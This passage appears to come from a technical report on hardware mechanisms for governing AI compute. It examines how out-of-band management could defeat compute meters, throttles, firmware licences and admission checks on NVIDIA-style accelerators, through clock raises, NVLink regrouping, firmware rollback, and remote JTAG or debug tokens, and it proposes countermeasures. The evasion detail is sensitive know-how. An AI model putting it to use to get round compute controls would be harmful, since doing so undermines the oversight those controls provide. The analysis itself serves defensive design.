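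Some records can be cleared without a reset. For example, NVIDIA's tool has a command that clears individual PCIe error counts. Those counts do not measure a workload, but anyone who uses a counter as evidence has to establish which commands can set it to zero.

### Dividing one GPU and grouping several

Multi-instance GPU (MIG) divides one NVIDIA GPU into as many as seven isolated instances, each with its own share of the processor and memory. The nsmd command turns MIG mode on or off. It has no field for the number or size of the instances, and no persistence option like the one for clocks. The GPU determines whether the mode survives a reset, and this may vary by model.

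Switching MIG on or off could break a rule that grants a customer one instance instead of a whole GPU, because the rule depends on the division staying in place, even though the switch does not give the chip more computing power. It could also cause a meter to miss work, because NVIDIA's performance queries specify an instance, and a meter that keeps reading one instance could miss work on the others. A meter for the whole chip would avoid this problem.

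In an NVL72 rack, the operator can divide the 72 GPUs into NVLink partitions, and GPUs in different partitions can't exchange data over NVLink. The operator defines these partitions in fabric-management software on the switch trays, so a filter on the GPU's own BMC would not intercept a request to change them. On an eight-GPU baseboard, similar software usually runs on the host.

Regrouping matters when a scheme limits how many accelerators may work together. If a licence permits eight and the operator merges all the groups, nine times as many GPUs can share data at NVLink speed, even though no GPU has exceeded a factory limit or run unapproved firmware. Petrie and Aarne's proposal to encrypt traffic between accelerators would be more robust to regrouping, because a new partition would connect the GPUs without giving them the keys to read each other's data.

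Even when nobody changes them, partitions only weakly limit cluster size, because GPUs in separate partitions may still communicate over the slower network between servers. A scheme to limit the size of a training run has to cover that network too.

### Pins that carry no message

Some controls work without any command. The power-reduction pins on an Open Compute module, described in the previous section, respond only to a voltage, which carries no sender identity, signature or sequence number that a protocol could check.

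NVIDIA's *nsm config cmd* can query the state of a "power brake" and a thermal alert on the baseboard. The B300's power telemetry also reports the brake's state. These are only readings, so they do not establish that the BMC can operate the brake.

Pulling a power-reduction pin slows the chip, which inconveniences its owner but rarely helps anyone get around a rule. Releasing the pin matters more if a safeguard uses it to hold a chip at low power, because someone with access to the board could then end the restriction by holding the pin at its normal voltage. A scheme that uses these pins should put both the pin and the component that drives it inside the secure enclosure, and compare the pin's state with the chip's measured power.

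### How a clock change defeats a meter

Consider a meter that counts running time and multiplies it by an assumed speed:

estimated operations = running time × assumed clock × operations per cycle

Suppose a regulator grants a developer 30 days of computation, metered on the basis that each chip is capped at 1,200 MHz. That is about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles per chip. The developer then uses the BMC to raise the limit, and the chip runs at 1,800 MHz. In 30 days it completes about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles, 1.5 times as many, so the meter records 30 days when the chip has done up to 45 days' worth of work at the original cap.

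The full gain applies only to compute-bound work. Work that waits for memory or other chips speeds up less. If a share *s* of the original running time depends on the clock, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / 1.5).

| Share of time that depends on the clock | Work done in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45 days' worth |
| 75% | 40 days' worth |
| 50% | 36 days' worth |
| 0% | 30 days' worth |

A power cap may also stop the chip from sustaining 1,800 MHz, unless the developer raises that too.

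Adding a utilisation reading would not fix the meter. nsmd can report how long a GPU has been busy, but the reading is the same for an hour of full use at 1,200 MHz as at 1,800 MHz. The meter has to record the actual clock throughout the period, or a count of cycles or operations that nobody can reset. Occasional clock readings would help less, because a developer could lower the clock whenever it expected a reading.

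Metering energy instead of time creates the opposite weakness, because a seemingly harmless reduction in clock speed could make the meter undercount work. Under the same rule of thumb for voltage, the energy per clock cycle falls with the square of the clock speed. If the meter is calibrated for 1,800 MHz and the chip runs at 1,200 MHz, each cycle takes about 44% of the expected energy. The chip could then do up to 2.25 times as much work per unit of energy as the meter counts, though more slowly. The real gain would be smaller, because some power use does not fall with the clock and voltage cannot fall indefinitely.

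### Slowing a chip as a safeguard

Clock control also matters to the newer idea of slowing an AI system down, instead of switching it off, when it may be dangerous. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to do this in a simulated NVIDIA A100. They compared prefill, in which a language model processes its prompt, with decode, in which it produces its answer one token at a time.

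Their preferred mechanisms restrict the chip's internal memory system. One reduces the usable part of the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. Cutting it to an eighth reduced prefill performance by 80% and decode by 3%. Another adds a delay to each cache request, and multiplying that delay by eight reduced decode performance by 80% and prefill by 3%. A third limits how fast the cache can respond, and a fourth limits how fast each core can access its local memory.

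Slowing the clock also worked, but less selectively. Reducing the clock of the chip's internal network to an eighth cut prefill performance by 87% and decode performance by 59%. Ma and Forzani left clock control out of their detailed designs because it was less selective, but they still consider it a valid coarse option. They suggest building it much like the circuits GPUs already use to adjust voltage and frequency.

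Reusing those circuits would conflict with out-of-band management. Ma and Forzani assume that software cannot see or reach the throttle, and that any outside signal that triggers it must pass a cryptographic check. If the throttle instead uses an ordinary clock limit that the BMC can also set, anyone with the BMC's credentials might be able to remove the throttle. The chip would need a separate ceiling that management commands cannot raise.

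Even the preferred mechanisms need protection from clock changes, because two of them count clock cycles. The limit on cache responses, for example, allows one response every set number of cycles. At one response every eight cycles, a section of the cache can send 150 million responses a second at 1,200 MHz and 225 million at 1,800 MHz. If a throttle halves the performance of a chip running at 1,200 MHz, someone who then raises all the relevant clocks by half could restore performance to 75% of its original level without changing the throttle. Designers could prevent this by locking the clocks while the throttle is active, or by setting the limit in responses per second.

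### Routine changes and broken guarantees

Operators could reasonably object that these are all ordinary settings within limits the manufacturer chose. A regulator that treated every new power cap as a possible violation would be overwhelmed by alerts, most of them for harmless changes.

The manufacturer's limits serve a different purpose, however. They keep the chip within what its hardware, power supply and cooling can tolerate. A speed of 1,800 MHz can be perfectly safe for the chip and still invalidate a meter that assumes 1,200. Whether a change breaks a guarantee depends on what the guarantee assumes:

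| Guarantee | Change that can break it | Change that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved code runs | None of these settings alone, if resets leave the check in force | Clock or power change within the firmware's range |
| Limit on operations, estimated from time | Higher clock, or a higher power cap that allows one | Lower clock |
| Limit on operations, estimated from energy | Lower clock or voltage | Higher clock, if energy per cycle rises |
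| Limit on operations, counted directly | Reset that erases the count | Clock or power change |
| Slowdown as a safeguard | Higher clock, or a reset that clears it | Lower clock |
| Limit on accelerators working together | Larger NVLink partition | Clock or power change |

A scheme can often avoid the problem by assuming the worst value that the firmware allows. If the chip can never exceed 1,800 MHz, a time-based meter can assume it runs at 1,800 MHz at all times, and no clock command can then push the real total above the estimate. However, this overcounts the usage of honest operators who run their chips more slowly. An operator running at 1,200 MHz would use up the 30-day allowance in 20 days.

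That drawback may be acceptable when the gap between the usual and maximum speeds is small. When the gap is large, counting operations inside the chip is fairer but requires new hardware or trustworthy firmware. Both approaches also depend on the signed firmware that sets the chip's limits.

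## Can firmware be replaced without crossing the host link?

Yes, an administrator can send new firmware to a server's BMC over the management network, and the BMC can pass it to the accelerator over a sideband bus. The Open Compute Project requires its accelerator modules to support this. Some guarantees depend on limits that firmware sets, so an admission control scheme has to control which firmware an accelerator runs as well as which workloads it accepts.

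On an NVIDIA GPU, the out-of-band path can replace the start-up code, which is stored in flash memory on the board. The driver's firmware images still cross the host link, where an admission check can inspect them.

### How an out-of-band update works

DMTF's *PLDM for Firmware Update Specification* sets out the standard procedure, PLDM Type 5. DMTF designed it so that a server could update its devices without running each vendor's tool in the host's operating system. An "update agent", usually part of a management controller, sends the firmware to the device. A typical update has six steps:

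1. An administrator logs in to the BMC and uploads a package through Redfish. The package's header lists the devices it is for, the version and size of each firmware image, and a checksum.
2. The update agent asks the device to enter update mode and sends it the list of images. The device then refuses other update requests until this one ends.
3. The device requests the image in pieces, giving the position and length of each piece.
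4. The device verifies the complete image and reports the result.
5. The device writes the image to permanent storage.
6. The update agent tells the device to activate the new firmware. Some devices switch to it immediately, while others mark it as pending until a reset or power cycle.

PLDM alone does not ensure that the firmware is genuine. The checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who altered an image could calculate a new checksum. DMTF leaves the verification method in step 4 to the device's maker, so a device could comply with PLDM without checking a signature. Some devices have no spare memory for an unverified image, so they write it to its final location as it arrives. They may overwrite the old firmware before verifying the new image, so the check at the next start-up matters more.

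A device can also act as a proxy for other devices behind it. DMTF does not specify how the proxy passes the firmware on, so a filter that understands PLDM might be unable to inspect the transfer from the proxy to the target device.

### NVIDIA's update sequence

NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B300 tells the operator to send updates to the BMC's network address, using an administrator's login. The operator first updates and restarts the BMC, then sends it one package for the motherboard and another for the GPU tray. The GPU-tray package updates the GPUs' start-up code, the NVLink switch chips, the FPGA and the external roots of trust in parallel.

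An external root of trust (eRoT) is a security chip that protects the firmware of another component, such as a BMC, a processor or an NVLink switch. Since a single firmware package can update both a component and its eRoT, a scheme that relies on an eRoT has to approve the eRoT's firmware too.

The sequence for a GB200 compute tray is similar. According to the *DGX GB200 Firmware Update Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025), the operator installs a BMC package and then an HMC package, which covers the HMC, two host processors, four GPUs, two FPGAs and several eRoTs. In NVIDIA's example, the tool skips components already up to date, and the new GPU firmware stays pending until a reset or power cycle. The NVLink switch trays have their own packages. The same management software can update many trays with one command.

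The HMC package in that example is 114 mebibytes. One SMBus connection at 1 MHz could carry it in about 18 minutes, not counting protocol overhead.

An operator may change the GPU firmware without specifically choosing to. According to Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, an HMC update on GB300 trays automatically includes the processor and GPU firmware. An approval for an "HMC update" should therefore list every image in the package.

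The host can still affect these updates. NVIDIA tells GB200 operators to have the operating system running when they update the GPUs' start-up code, and GPU activity can prevent the same update on a B300. But the package goes through the BMC, so a check on the host link cannot inspect it.

NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* explains that an eRoT and the component it protects each have two firmware slots, one active and one inactive. An update overwrites the inactive slot. After a successful restart, the slots swap roles, and a "background copy" writes the new version over the old one. The copy can take a few minutes, during which the previous version is still on the board.

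A scheme should check both slots, because the copy does not always happen automatically. The operator starts the copy by hand for a B300's BMC and host start-up firmware. The source code for NVIDIA's nsmd command-line tool also has a status field that shows whether the background copy is enabled or disabled.

Updates can also affect the scheme's other defences. Near the end of the B300 sequence, a power cycle resets the BMC to its factory settings and login. Operators would need to restore any filter rules or account restrictions stored in the BMC's settings before reconnecting it to the management network. An update can also open new paths. The B200 edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* lists BMC version 25.12.11 as the minimum for out-of-band updates to storage drives and the trusted platform module, a chip that protects the host's keys. An inventory of management paths made before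 that BMC update would be incomplete afterwards.

### What secure boot checks

The Open Compute Project requires a module to check its firmware every time it starts. The first code to run comes from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody may patch on a production device. This code uses a built-in public key to check the signature on the next piece of firmware, and no changeable code may run until its signature passes. Firmware delivered out-of-band must go through the same check. A compromised BMC could deliver an altered image, but a compliant module would refuse to run it unless someone also defeated the signature check, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage.

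In NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the security processor that checks the driver's firmware starts from ROM as soon as the GPU has power, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The first image it accepts then verifies and loads the GPU's main system firmware.

A signature check does not stop an operator from installing an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the Open Compute Project requires anti-rollback protection. The device stores a minimum security version number in memory that cannot be rewritten, and rejects firmware with a lower number.

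The security version is separate from the release version, and several releases can share the same security version. Suppose releases 1, 2 and 3 have security versions 5, 5 and 6. A device with a minimum security version of 5 accepts all three. If release 2 fixes a fault in the operation counter, the operator can still go back to release 1. Raising the minimum to 6 would prevent that, but it would also block release 2.

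Installing an update may not raise the minimum security version. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming standard that covers Intel GPUs, has separate functions for reading and setting it. NVIDIA's nsmd also has a separate command for setting it, which must include a number obtained from an earlier command that permits irreversible changes. NVIDIA's definitions of these messages have no field for an outside approver's signature. A scheme that depends on the minimum has to confirm that the operator raised it.

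The Open Compute Project also requires a way to revoke a signing key if it leaks. For example, the Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots, accepts 16 signing keys, and the first 15 can be revoked, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. Revoking a key blocks all firmware signed with it, good or bad. A scheme should therefore approve replacement firmware before the vendor revokes the key that signed an approved version.

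### Recovery and the flash chip

A failed update could leave an accelerator unable to start, so the Open Compute Project requires a way to recover it. The module should have an active copy of its firmware and a recovery copy, which is the last version known to work. If both fail, the BMC should be able to send a replacement over the sideband through PLDM. The replacement still has to pass secure boot.

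During recovery, the accelerator's normal firmware may not be running, so an approval check built into it may be unavailable while the BMC installs a replacement. The check would be safer in the ROM code, an eRoT or the guarantee processor. The recovery copy also needs approval, because a fault in the active copy could make the accelerator revert to it.

PLDM may not be the only way to write firmware. The firmware is usually stored in a flash memory chip, and a controller or a technician's tool wired directly to that chip could change its contents without sending a PLDM message. Secure boot would still check the new contents at the next start-up. The Open Compute Project also requires protection against changes made after the signature check but before the code runs. A device can provide this by copying the firmware into its internal memory before checking it.

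A code signature may not cover the settings stored nearby. On NVIDIA GPUs, the InfoROM memory area holds persistent settings, including confidential-computing mode and the NVLink configuration. The security processor accepts commands that change these settings without replacing any firmware. A scheme should put the flash chip and its wiring inside the secure enclosure and check the settings separately from the code.

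### Genuine firmware and approved firmware

A vendor's signature proves who made the firmware, but admission control depends on whether the scheme has approved that version for that device at that time. Even if the vendor is honest and secure boot works perfectly, a device can run signed firmware that the scheme has not approved.

A valid signature may not guarantee that an image is an ordinary production release. NVIDIA's BMC code distinguishes debug, production, external and "DOT" signing, and some of the switch packages in the GB200 guide's examples have "dbg-signed" in their names, although this does not establish that a production switch would accept them. NVIDIA also warns that packages for one kind of GB200 system differ from those for the reference design. An approval should therefore identify the exact image by a hash of its contents rather than by its version name.

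Three cases show where a signature check falls short.

The first is a new version that the scheme never approved. In NVIDIA's GB200 example, the operator updates the GPUs from version 97.00.82.00.13 to 97.00.82.00.19. If the scheme has approved only the older version, the new one still passes secure boot and anti-rollback checks. The new version might only fix bugs, or it might change a clock limit or a counter that a guarantee uses, and someone has to review it to find out.

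Most unapproved updates will probably be harmless, and some will fix urgent security flaws. A slow approval process would leave accelerators exposed to those flaws, so a scheme needs a faster route for security fixes. It may also have to approve versions that operators install only as a step towards a later one. On a DGX B200, some old start-up code is incompatible with the latest version, so the operator has to install an intermediate version first. If the scheme approved only the latest version, the operator could not install it without breaking the rules.

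An operator could also reinstall an older signed release that the scheme no longer approves. For example, the scheme might withdraw approval after someone finds that the release undercounts operations. The vendor may see no security reason to raise the minimum version, because the fault does not endanger its customers, and the old release would then pass every check that the vendor provides.

A firmware replacement may be hardest to detect when the operator installs an approved version while the guarantee processor is off. This does little harm if no other version ran, but the operator could have installed an unapproved version, used it for some work and then restored the approved one. The firmware would still match the guarantee processor's list when the processor restarted.

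Ordinary power arrangements could create such a gap. DMTF distinguishes a full power cycle from one that typically leaves auxiliary power on. If the guarantee processor ran on main power and the management controllers ran on auxiliary power, the controllers could keep working while the guarantee processor was off. A permanent count of firmware updates would reveal the extra installations. NVIDIA's list of eRoT measurements includes a count for debug tokens, the signed files that unlock debug functions, but not one for firmware updates.

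| Case | Vendor signature | Minimum version | List of approved versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, never approved | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Older version, approval withdrawn | Passes | Fails only if below the minimum | Fails |
| Approved version, installed while the guarantee processor was off | Passes | Passes | Passes, but earlier firmware is unknown |

### Remedies for firmware

One remedy is to require a second signature on firmware from whoever runs the admission scheme. NVIDIA does something similar in DRIVE OS, its software for vehicles. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* describes firmware that carries signatures from both NVIDIA and the equipment maker, each checked separately. In an admission scheme, the approver's key would replace the equipment maker's.

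The second signature should cover the firmware's hash, the device's identity and an expiry date, so that it establishes current approval for a particular device. The device would need a trustworthy clock to enforce the date. PLDM could carry the approval without a new protocol, because a package can include optional data for the device. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Update*, a draft specification for an open root of trust, lists "authenticated and authorized" updates as a goal and has an optional field for a manifest that describes the update. The draft's update steps do not specify who must authorise an update.

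Existing accelerators would be harder to change. Nobody can add the second check to ROM code on a device that has shipped, so the vendor would have to put it in later firmware. The device would then need a minimum version that blocks every release without the check. Otherwise an operator could remove the requirement by reinstalling one of those releases.

A single approver could be bribed, hacked or slow, so a scheme could divide the authority among several. Petrie and Aarne propose this for changes to a guarantee processor's rules, which would take effect only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance agreed. Accelerator firmware could use the same arrangement. With five approvers and a threshold of three, an update could go ahead even if two refused or lost their keys, while a dishonest update would need three to collude. Two rival states would probably each insist that every update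 carry their signature, which would give each a veto over urgent security fixes.

Different changes could have different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. Such a change should have the highest threshold, because one bad approval could remove every later safeguard.

A minimum version is simpler than a second signature, and many devices already support one. It can permanently block old releases but not new ones, and it cannot reject a faulty release while still allowing an earlier one. A list of forbidden versions could do that, and NVIDIA provides a tool that can add such a list to a firmware image for its network cards. But this list would still allow new releases that nobody has reviewed, so a list of approved versions offers stronger protection.

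The guarantee processor could also keep the host link closed after every reset until the accelerator's signed measurements match an approved version. This would not require changing the accelerator's ROM code, but it would require trusting the vendor's identity certificates. NVIDIA issues eRoT certificates from its own root and does not support alternatives.

On an NVIDIA GPU, the host link would have to open in two stages, because the driver sends part of the firmware over it. At first, the guarantee processor would allow only the messages needed for start-up. Once the remaining firmware had loaded, the processor would check the measurements again and then admit workloads. It would also have to repeat the check whenever new firmware became active, since some devices can switch firmware without a reset.

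If the link stays closed whenever the guarantee processor has no power, this remedy also removes most of the danger in the third case. An operator could install unapproved firmware during the gap but could not send the accelerator ordinary work over the host link. The settings would still need checking afterwards, because the unapproved firmware might have changed them.

### Licences enforced by firmware

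Firmware updates can also add controls. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed offline licensing, a firmware update that would make an AI chip depend on a licence. It was meant to prevent unregulated training of dangerous models, and might also have let manufacturers sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

Petrie estimated that existing chips could support the proposed licence check within a year if they had three fairly common features: firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Without verification, an owner could install firmware with the licence check removed. Rollback protection would stop the owner from returning to a release made before the check existed, and secure memory could preserve the licence record through a reset. An out-of-band update has to pass these same protections.

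Those protections cannot make an owner install the new firmware. A manufacturer could put it on new chips before sale, but owners of existing chips would have little reason to accept an update that restricted them, so a regulator would need some way to require it.

In later work, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as cryptographic keys that unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. If the chip counted its operations correctly, the clock changes discussed earlier would not stretch the allowance, because running the chip faster would use up the licence sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents periodic authorisation as a supplement to export controls, one that would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not provide perfect security.

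Petrie and Aarne suggest making each new licence conditional on evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. They also point out that auditors may struggle to verify firmware on a proprietary chip. Petrie had presented the firmware version as a step towards more secure hardware. A firmware update could not remove the embedded off-switches that Petrie proposed in 2025.

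## What do JTAG and other debug ports expose?

A debug port can expose an accelerator's registers, its memory and sometimes its keys. Firmware can reject an ordinary management command, but a debugger can halt the processor that runs the firmware and rewrite its memory.

### From factory test to memory access

JTAG is named after the Joint Test Action Group, which formed in 1985 to find a way to test the solder joints between chips and circuit boards. Poor joints were a common fault, and chips had begun to connect through contacts on their undersides, where a technician's probe could not reach. The group's solution, an IEEE standard since 1990, gives each chip a small port for testing its connections.

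The port has four signals and an optional fifth that resets the test logic. One wire carries data in, another carries data out, and a third is a clock. The fourth, mode select, determines whether the incoming bits are an instruction or data. Inside the chip, the bits pass through a shift register, a row of one-bit cells in which each clock tick moves every bit to the next cell. To test solder joints, the tester shifts a pattern into cells at one chip's pins, has the chip drive the pattern onto those pins, and reads what arrives at the next chip.

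A single JTAG connector on a board may give access to many chips, because chips can be linked in a chain, with the data output of each wired to the data input of the next. The BYPASS instruction shortens a chip's section of the chain to a single bit so that the tester can work on another chip.

The JTAG standard was designed for testing solder joints, but it lets chip makers add their own instructions, including ones that read memory. A typical debug instruction connects the shift register to a debug module on the chip's internal bus. The debugger shifts in an address and a read command, the module fetches the contents, and the debugger shifts them out. Writing works similarly. Other JTAG instructions halt a processor, step it through a program or change its registers, including the one that determines which program instruction runs next.

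Chip makers also use the port for scan tests, which link the small circuits that hold a chip's working state into long chains. These chains can expose values that have no memory address. *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip* (2024) describes attacks that recover cipher keys from internal registers or from compressed test results. The attacker must know the chain's layout and control the test precisely, but existing countermeasures are limited or costly, according to the paper.

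The Open Compute Project lists three uses of JTAG on accelerator modules: register dumps, memory dumps and debug access. It does not specify which registers or how much memory, so what the port exposes depends on the vendor's design.

### Why debug access is the most serious bypass

Admission control inspects code before it enters the accelerator. A debugger can change that code once it is in memory, so the chip can run unapproved code even though every earlier check was sound. Secure boot has the same gap because it checks firmware only at start-up. A measurement taken then would still match the approved version after someone altered the running copy.

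Other safeguards are just as exposed if the port reaches the circuits that implement them. A debugger could overwrite the total in an operation counter or remove a clock ceiling that no management command can raise. It might also have a separate path to the accelerator registers that El-Hadedy's gate hides from the processor.

Someone who copied an interlock's traffic encryption keys through a debug port could still use them elsewhere after disconnecting the debugger. With a chip's attestation key, they could sign reports that make another chip look compliant. JTAG's low speed doesn't protect these keys, because at 10 MHz it can carry a 256-bit key in about 26 microseconds, before protocol overhead.

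A chip's designers can limit the damage by keeping keys in a separate security block that the general debug port cannot read. An outsider would need the vendor's documentation or tests on the chip to confirm that they did.

### Serial consoles and RShim

A UART console is usually less powerful than JTAG, but the risk depends on the software it connects to. If the firmware only prints log messages, someone connected to the console can learn about the chip's state but cannot change it. If the start-up code accepts typed commands, they may be able to change settings or memory before the normal checks begin.

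Serial consoles can also be reached over a network. In an example from NVIDIA's manual for the BMC on its NVLink switches, the BMC offers a serial console over IPMI and SSH, with up to 15 sessions at once.

NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which contain their own Arm processors and run their own operating system, have a broader interface called RShim. According to NVIDIA's *SoC Management Interface (RShim)*, the host can use RShim over PCIe to send the card a boot image, reset its Arm processors, open a console and create a private network link to it. The card's own BMC can use RShim over USB. Only one of the two controls the interface at a time, but either can request a transfer of control.

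RShim matters to admission control because Petrie and Aarne recommend that outside developers build the interlock into a network card. If the card were like BlueField, RShim would give access to the processor that runs the interlock. Secure boot on the card could reject an unapproved image, but someone could still use RShim to reset the processor, so the card would have to block traffic whenever the interlock was not running.

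A server's main BMC can enable, lock or disable the host's access to RShim if the card recognises that BMC as trusted. A locked interface can reopen without a reset, while a disabled one needs a new command and a host power cycle. These settings cover only the host's PCIe route, so an inspector would have to check the USB route from the card's BMC separately.

### When "physical access" works over a network

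The Open Compute Project requires vendors to disable remote access to debug functions that can read or write memory, read registers or alter the flow of a program. Vendors should re-enable these functions only through physical access or cryptographically authorised tokens. The rule lists JTAG and UART as examples.

The physical-access option relies on the attacker being off site, which is a reasonable assumption for a cloud tenant or a hacker. But a developer that owns the data centre has technicians who open servers every day. Needing physical access still limits such a developer somewhat, because a technician with a probe can work on only a few machines at a time.

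A BMC wired to the JTAG port removes most of that limit. The idea dates back to at least 2006, when Brown, Emerson and colleagues patented JTAG in a remote server management controller for Hewlett-Packard (*Method and apparatus for providing JTAG functionality*). Intel's At-Scale Debug, described in the *Intel ASD/ACD Guide*, lets engineers debug Xeon server processors through the BMC.

Google engineers have shown that the method is practical in data centres. In *Remote and Probeless Debug Methodology for Data Center Silicon Debugs*, Kallimatada, Sunkari and Kapchits (2025) used the JTAG controller already inside the BMC to diagnose faulty server processors. Their first version was about 30 times slower than a physical probe, because each memory read required many small JTAG operations, and every operation had to cross the network and back. They then moved the software that generates those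 operations onto the BMC, so that only the original request and the final result crossed the network. This brought the speed close to that of a probe.

Lauterbach's *New GTL Plugin to Debug Servers via I3C or JTAG* (2026) announced a commercial tool for debugging servers over a network with their cases closed, mainly for laboratories that test machines before production. The tool supports I3C, which an Open Compute module can use for its required management bus. If a chip accepts debug commands over that bus, leaving the JTAG pins unconnected would not remove debug access.

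These examples concern host processors and servers, so they do not establish that any particular accelerator's JTAG port connects to a BMC. If one does, the accelerator receives the same electrical signals from the BMC as from a technician's probe, so it cannot enforce a rule against remote debugging by examining the JTAG signals alone. Either the board's designer has to leave the BMC disconnected from the JTAG wires, or the chip has to require a token from every user, local or remote.

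Debug access needs two authorisation checks, one when the user connects to the BMC and another on the chip, as Venkatesh (2019) proposed in *Remote Debug Feature Proposal for Arm (Aarch64) based Servers using OpenBMC*. The on-chip check matters more under a governance scheme, because the operator controls the BMC's accounts.

### Fuses and lifecycle states

A chip's debug port needs to be open in the factory and closed in the data centre. Designers often record this change in fuses, a one-time memory that cannot be reset. The fuses define a lifecycle state, which determines the debug functions that work.

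Two open designs show how this works in detail. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes Caliptra, a security block that designers can build into a larger chip. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes an open security chip whose lifecycle controller Caliptra reuses. The two designs have nearly the same lifecycle states, but they differ on whether anyone may debug a chip in production.

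| State | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Factory testing | Debug and test functions on | Debug and test functions on |
| Manufacturing or development | Debug on, test functions off | Debug on, test functions off |
| Production | Off, but a signed request can unlock debug | Off, with no unlock |
| Production, no return for repair | Off, but a signed request can unlock debug | Off, with no unlock |
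| Return for repair | Debug and test functions on | Debug and test functions on |
| Scrap | Chip dead, but its state is still readable | Chip dead, but its state is still readable |

Important state changes require a secret token, which the chip compares with a stored value. To put a production chip into the repair state, Caliptra requires a token and a signal on a particular pin, while OpenTitan requires a token unique to the device. In both designs, the chip cannot return to the production state afterwards.

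Protection is weaker before a chip reaches production. The token that takes an OpenTitan chip out of its initial state is the same for every device. Caliptra's manufacturing unlock also relies on a secret token instead of a fresh signature, because the chip is assumed to be still in an authorised facility. A government that helped build the hardware could divert chips at this stage and keep them debuggable. A scheme should therefore register a chip only after confirming that it has entered a production state.

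Someone who has the chip in a laboratory may also be able to defeat a lock set by fuses. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) re-enabled debug on a microcontroller whose one-time memory was meant to permanently disable it. The attack used about $250,000 of equipment and destructive preparation of the chip. A state could afford that, but repeating it across thousands of accelerators would be much harder than sending a command through their BMCs.

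### Debug tokens

A debug token opens the port without changing the lifecycle state. A safe token should work on only one device and only once. Caliptra's production unlock achieves this in five steps:

1. Someone raises a "debug intent" pin before the security block leaves reset.
2. The hardware erases Caliptra's device secrets before opening any debug interface.
3. The debugger requests an unlock level, and the chip replies with its identifier and a random 48-byte challenge.
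4. The key holder signs the reply with two algorithms, one of them designed to resist quantum computers.
5. The chip checks that the public keys match the fused record for that level, verifies the signatures and grants the level.

Because the signature covers the chip's identifier and a random challenge, it can't be used on another chip or reused later. By default, Caliptra supports eight debug levels, each with its own keys. One level unlocks Caliptra itself, and the chip's designer decides what the others unlock.

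The pin is meant to prevent software alone from starting the process, but a board designer could wire it to an output that the BMC controls. Anyone who treats the pin as evidence of physical presence therefore has to check how it is wired on each board.

OpenTitan's designers considered a temporary unlock for production chips and rejected it as too dangerous, because an outsider could take over the device without its processor detecting it. They also thought a proper version would need limits on time and power cycles, which would require a protected timer and a permanent record of restarts.

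NVIDIA uses debug tokens on its switches, and an administrator can install them without physical access to the machine. In NVIDIA's manual, the administrator asks the BMC over Redfish to collect a token request from each external root of trust. The example covers five, which protect the BMC, the host processor, an FPGA and two NVLink switch chips. The administrator then downloads the requests, has them bundled with debug firmware and signed on separate servers, and installs the result through the BMC's ordinary firmware update service.

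This fits the Open Compute rule, which accepts an authorised token in place of physical access. But a filter that allows all firmware updates would also let the token through. The manual does not list the functions a token unlocks, so an inspector cannot tell from it whether a token opens JTAG.

After installation, the BMC can report each root of trust's serial number, whether it has a token, and whether it belongs to a production or debug system. This report covers only the current state. The manual's firmware update log names a component for erasing debug tokens, so an operator may be able to install a token, use it and then remove it. The debug-token count in NVIDIA's eRoT measurements could help reveal this.

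Tokens also appear in NVIDIA's management software for accelerator boards. Yadav's *Correct event supported check in nsmEventConfig* is a change to nsmd, and its source listing includes a directory named "debug-token". The change's sample log comes from an HMC. The directory name does not show which GPUs accept tokens or what the tokens unlock.

### Who should hold the unlocking key?

In ordinary commerce, there is good reason to give a chip's owner a say in debug access, because a debugger can expose the owner's data. The CHIPS Alliance wants Caliptra to let the platform owner authorise lifecycle changes. Silicon Labs goes further on one of its wireless chips, where whoever holds the private key for signing firmware can also create a debug token.

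Neither arrangement suits a scheme in which the owner may try to get around the rules. An owner with sole control of the key could open the port at any time. Using one key for both firmware and debugging is also risky, because anyone who stole it could defeat both secure boot and the debug lock.

The vendor is a better choice for domestic regulation, provided that a regulator can audit every token it signs. Between rival states, one side would have jurisdiction over the vendor and could order it to sign tokens secretly, so the other side would reasonably want tokens to require its own signature.

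Requiring every party to agree is more practical for debugging than for firmware updates, because a veto usually affects only one faulty chip, which the operator can replace. Google's experience suggests the number of cases would be manageable. Kallimatada and colleagues handle many hardware returns each month, but only a small number show the processor faults that lead to detailed failure analysis.

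Caliptra's separate levels would allow a compromise in which the vendor alone could unlock a level that reads error registers, while access to memory or program flow would also need the scheme's approval. Two organisations might even split Caliptra's existing pair of signatures, with each holding one private key. But if someone broke one of the signature algorithms, the holder of the other key would have sole control.

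### What should the chip erase first?

A chip should erase its secret keys before it opens a debug port that could reach them. A valid token shows that someone approved the debugging, but it doesn't stop the engineer from copying a key and using it later. Caliptra erases its secrets as soon as it detects a debug request, before checking the signature, so even a failed request erases them.

OpenTitan adds a stronger protection by having its hardware derive keys from the lifecycle state and other secrets, so a chip's keys in the repair state differ from its keys in production. Someone debugging a chip in the repair state cannot recreate the production keys or use them to impersonate a compliant device. OpenTitan also erases the owner's stored data before the chip enters the repair state.

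Caliptra erases its own secrets and can signal the rest of the chip to do the same, but the chip's designer has to build that response. On an accelerator, it should erase the interlock's keys and any model weights in memory. Encrypting the memory would make erasure faster, because erasing one key would make all the weights unreadable.

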